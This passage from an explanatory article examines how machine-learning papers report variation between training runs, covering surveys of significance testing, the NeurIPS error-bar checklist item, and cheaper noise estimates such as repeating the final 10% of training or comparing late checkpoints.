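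In their simulations, comparing single runs against a fixed threshold gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. Comparing averages of 50 runs against the same threshold missed about 90%. The new rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. But the fixed threshold was two standard deviations, the size of a typical published gain, so it was bound to miss smaller ones. The simulations are good evidence against a fixed threshold, but not against a t-test, whose threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows.

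If scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gain of $0.95\sigma$. The rule therefore depends on how large a gain is relative to training noise, not on how useful it is. A gain of 0.07 points would qualify on QQP, where retrained models varied by 0.07 points, but a gain of 4 points would fall short on a task with 5 points of noise. The rule is also lenient when there are few runs, because the interval is wide and only its upper end has to exceed 0.75.

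The new method beats baseline B with all five invented seeds, so the paired estimate of $P(A>B)$ is 100%, and a bootstrap interval around it has zero width. Comparing every run of one method with every run of the other gives 78%, counting ties as half. The 78% is more useful to somebody who will train one model and wants to know how often the new method would beat B.

Agarwal and colleagues use a similar probability, averaged over tasks, to describe results without setting a cut-off. On Procgen, a collection of 16 video games, they examined pairs of algorithms in which one was claimed to improve on the other. Several of the claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the earlier algorithm on a randomly chosen game. For another, UCB-DrAC, the chance was 40% to 50%.

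## How many papers report repeated runs, and what can be done when a second run costs too much?

Reports on new language models rarely mention a second training run. Türkoğlu examined 40 randomly chosen reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only four reported more than one training run or gave a spread between runs. All four appeared between 2020 and 2023, although 26 of the 40 reports date from 2024 or later.

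Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report independently. They agreed on the number of runs in 95% of cases, and a third model, Grok 4.7, decided the rest. A script confirmed that the quotations they relied on appear in the reports, but no human has checked the coding. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain why none of the sampled reports mentioned repeated runs. If three of the 41 eligible reports from 2024 onward had mentioned them, a random sample of 26 would have missed all three only about 5% of the time.

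Some teams may have repeated a run without mentioning it. The sample also leaves out 80 of the 171 model designs in the software library Türkoğlu drew it from, because their documentation links to no paper.

Repeated runs are much more common in graph learning, where the networks usually take far less compute to train. Ritzert found that the share of papers giving standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there. The same papers often contain baseline scores that are too low, so reporting a standard deviation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

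### Significance tests and intervals

Other surveys counted papers that used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, whatever the source of the noise. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covered 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) covered text-generation preprints from 2022 to 2024. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In a neighbouring field, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) drew on a sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain faults.

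| Survey | What counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | A significance test on a difference between automatic scores | 65.0% in 2011, the highest year, with a sharp fall since 2016 |
| Garces Arias and colleagues | Statistical inference, such as tests or confidence intervals | 32.6% in 2022, 28.0% in 2024 |
| Bean and colleagues | Uncertainty estimates or tests used to compare results | 16.0% |
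| Destefanis and colleagues | Formal statistical inference | About 45% |

The cost of computing probably doesn't explain the low figure for benchmark papers. Benchmark researchers test finished models and have every model's answers, so they could calculate a paired interval without training anything. The figure is also approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across the survey's questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

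The fall in text-generation papers is weaker evidence. If the papers were a random sample, a drop of 4.6 points would be statistically significant only with about 765 or more papers from each year. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite the drop as a decline in papers on language-model evaluation, but the papers it covers are about text generation.

In machine translation, the share of papers reporting a significance test peaked at 65.0%, but that was 26 of only 40 papers, and a paper counted if it reported even one test. The usual tests resampled or shuffled the sentences translated by systems that were already trained, so they didn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

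Copying a rival's score from an earlier paper also makes testing harder, because a paired test needs both systems' translations and a copied score comes without them. Marie and colleagues found that papers rarely did this before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. The practice is also common in reports on open-weight models. In Türkoğlu's sample, 22 of the 40 reports took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran all the rival models under one set-up.

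Authors who ran no significance test often judged a difference by its size. Marie and colleagues show that even a large difference in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference, may not be statistically significant. They took the output of a Japanese–English system that scored 25.5 and replaced its last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The score fell to 18.7, but a paired bootstrap found no significant difference, because about 37% of bootstrap samples leave out the altered sentence, and in those samples the two outputs are identical.

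### The NeurIPS checklist

Authors attach a checklist to papers they submit to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In item 7, they state whether the paper reports correctly defined error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification.

Under the accompanying guidelines, authors should answer yes if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also name the source of variation, such as the starting parameters or the data split, explain the calculation and its assumptions, and state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. Following these guidelines would prevent many misreadings of ± figures. However, authors can choose which source of variation to measure, so a team can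 answer yes with error bars for the test questions alone, without training a second model.

In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) propose a way to train a language model on many machines, each of which exchanges parameters with only one or two others at a time. They do not report repeated full runs because, they write, "full repeated-seed runs are often prohibitively expensive". Instead, they looked for the same trends with different numbers of machines, communication patterns and model sizes.

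Under the guidelines for Item 8, on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed runs. This could help readers judge how many attempts it took to get a highlighted score.

### The case for a single run

Repeating a training run in full doubles the computing time. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing time for models of four sizes. A model with 1.6 billion parameters took 1,536 GPU hours, or about two days on 32 GPUs. One with 8 billion parameters took 3,905 GPU hours, although it trained on half as much text. Comparing the paper's method with standard training once at each of the four sizes took about 18,600 GPU hours. Training every model with three seeds would have taken almost 56,000.

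Instead of repeating a run with a second seed, a team could spend the time training a different size of model or using another collection of text, which may be more informative. Training noise can also be small compared with the gain. When Yamaguchi and colleagues retrained their 3-billion-parameter model, its average score over ten benchmarks varied by half a point, while the gain was almost 2 points.

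A single run is also less of a problem when a report only presents a finished model for people to use. Twelve of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample claim no new design or training technique. The other 28 claim at least one, and readers will expect it to work in their own training runs.

However, the training noise of the largest models is still unknown, and a few repeats of a smaller model may miss an occasional bad run.

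Several cheaper checks give partial information about training noise. The table shows the extra training that each would need for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Check | Extra GPU hours per repeat | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Second full run | 1,536 | Starting parameters and data order |
| Smaller model with another seed (600 million parameters) | 776 | Starting parameters and data order |
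| Last 10% of training repeated | About 154 | Text used in the final stretch |
| Late checkpoints compared | 0 | Point at which training stops |

Testing the finished model several times also avoids extra training, but it measures only evaluation noise.

### Repeating the last 10% of training

Gao and colleagues propose MeCo, a method that puts each document's web address in front of its text during the first 90% of training. The model then finishes training on ordinary documents. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, MeCo raised the average over ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7.

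The researchers ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they returned to a checkpoint of the standard model, saved after 90% of training, and completed the remaining 10% twice more, using different text each time. The three finished models, including the original, had average benchmark scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation on individual benchmarks was as high as 0.9 points, but much of this variation cancelled out in the average.

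All three models had the same starting parameters and learned from the same text for the first 90% of training. If chance made that shared part unusually successful, all three would benefit. The noise from a full training run is therefore probably larger than this check measured. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the noise from the last 10%, whose true standard deviation could be as high as 0.6 points.

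The check also leaves out noise from question sampling, which matters more here. Gao and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, MeCo's 1-point gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points from question sampling. The gain is ten times the standard deviation between the repeated endings, but only about twice this standard error. For benchmarks with more than 1,000 questions, using all of them would improve the comparison and take much less compute than training another model.

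This uncertainty also affects the paper's main claim, that MeCo matches standard training with 33% less data. The evidence is that a MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens and a standard model trained on 240 billion both scored 56.7. Question sampling alone gives the difference a 95% interval of about ±1 point. That is as large as the standard model's gain from the extra 80 billion tokens, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger than 33%.

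### Variation between late checkpoints

Developers usually save many checkpoints during a long run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, use the variation between the last $n$ of them as a measure of noise that needs no further training. They divide the standard deviation of the checkpoints' scores, $s$, by the mean score, $\bar x$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar x}$$

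If five checkpoints score 54.0, 54.4, 54.0, 54.4 and 54.2, the standard deviation is 0.2 points and the noise is 0.37%.

To find out whether this measure reflects training noise, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting parameters, and the other ten differed only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between models. The squared correlation ($R^2$) between the two kinds of variation was 0.82 for the models with different starting parameters and 0.86 for those with different data orders.

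These strong correlations don't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large. If training noise were always three times the checkpoint noise, $R^2$ would be 1, but using checkpoint noise as the estimate of training noise would still be wrong by a factor of three. Late checkpoints can therefore show which benchmarks are noisiest, but using them to put an error bar on a gain would require knowing the ratio between the two kinds of noise, for instance from repeated runs of a similar model.

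Heineman and colleagues also use checkpoint noise to choose benchmarks. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores in a group, divided by the group's mean score. They then divide the signal by the checkpoint noise to get the signal-to-noise ratio.

They applied this to models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models ranked the two in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters did. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio, and this ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in agreement across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted agreement well. HellaSwag, for example, had little noise, but the models' scores on it were also close together.

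A team that can afford only one run can use this ratio to decide which benchmarks to weight most heavily, ideally before seeing how the new method scores. It can also average the scores of several late checkpoints, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with six. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging made small models better predictors of large ones. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in when training stops, but all the checkpoints still share one set of starting parameters and one data order.

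### Several seeds at a small scale

Training small models from scratch with several seeds measures the effects of starting parameters and data order. It can also reveal that a method sometimes fails altogether. Gao and colleagues could have trained five 600-million-parameter models for the cost of their one standard 8-billion-parameter run.

Researchers can save more by repeating only the baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did for most of their tests of changes to the Transformer. Suppose the baseline has $m$ runs, the new method has one, and both have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between the new score and the baseline's mean then has a standard error of

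$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

With three baseline runs and one run of the new method, the difference between the new result and the baseline mean has a standard deviation of $1.15\sigma$, compared with $1.41\sigma$ for one run of each method. But researchers also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the baseline runs, so the new result must differ from the baseline mean by about 5.0 times the measured standard deviation to be significant. This multiple falls to 3.0 with five baseline runs and 2.4 with ten. The same baseline runs can be reused for many new methods, although testing many methods requires a stricter threshold.

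This design can be misleading if the new method is less stable than the baseline, because a single run doesn't show how much the new method's results vary.

Small-scale results may also not apply to larger models. MeCo appeared to help the 600-million-parameter model less than it helped models with at least a billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues describe the trend as somewhat noisy. HybridNorm failed to train at the larger of the two sizes that Zhao and colleagues tried. On some difficult benchmarks, small models do no better than random guessing, so the variation between seeds mostly reflects luck in guessing and gives little idea of how much a capable model's score would vary.

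### The same direction in every experiment

A gain is more convincing if it appears in several training runs, even when each run uses a different set-up. Gao and colleagues compared MeCo with standard training at four model sizes on one collection of text, and at one of those sizes on two other collections. MeCo had the higher average in all six comparisons. If MeCo made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of the same method scoring higher in all six would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

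Researchers who know the size of each gain can use a paired t-test instead of only counting how often the method wins. The gains vary because of real differences between the set-ups as well as noise, so their spread will usually overstate the noise.

These comparisons also show whether the method works in other conditions, which a second seed does not. But they may share errors. All six used the same benchmarks, so a set of questions that happened to suit MeCo could have raised its score every time. Authors can also leave out a set-up in which the method did worse. Readers can be more confident in a consistent result if the authors list every set-up they tried.

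A consistent direction is also less useful when a paper claims that two methods perform about equally well. Cagnasso and colleagues report that their method beats other decentralised methods in one setting and is competitive with DiLoCo, an established method, in another. Repeating the comparison with different model sizes and numbers of machines can support the first claim. To judge the second, readers need to know how large a difference would matter and whether the experiment was precise enough to rule it out. The paper measures performance by loss, which usually varies less between runs than benchmark scores do, but single runs still don't show how much it varied here.

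### Stating that there was only one run

Türkoğlu proposes that authors report more than one run or state that a result comes from a single run. Adding that statement takes no extra computing, but reports often leave it out. For example, OLMoE's developers compared each of their new design choices with an alternative and disclosed their training data and computing time, but did not say how many runs their results came from. The report on Mistral 7B doesn't give the number either.

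If authors don't report how many runs produced a score, readers may mistake one run's score for an average. If authors say that they trained each model once, as Gao and colleagues do, readers know to look for a noise estimate from a model of comparable size, trained in a similar way and scored on the same kind of benchmark average.

The statement is most useful if it also covers unreported runs. A team that trained a model four times and published the best result could truthfully say that the score comes from a single run, and readers would not know to allow for the selection.
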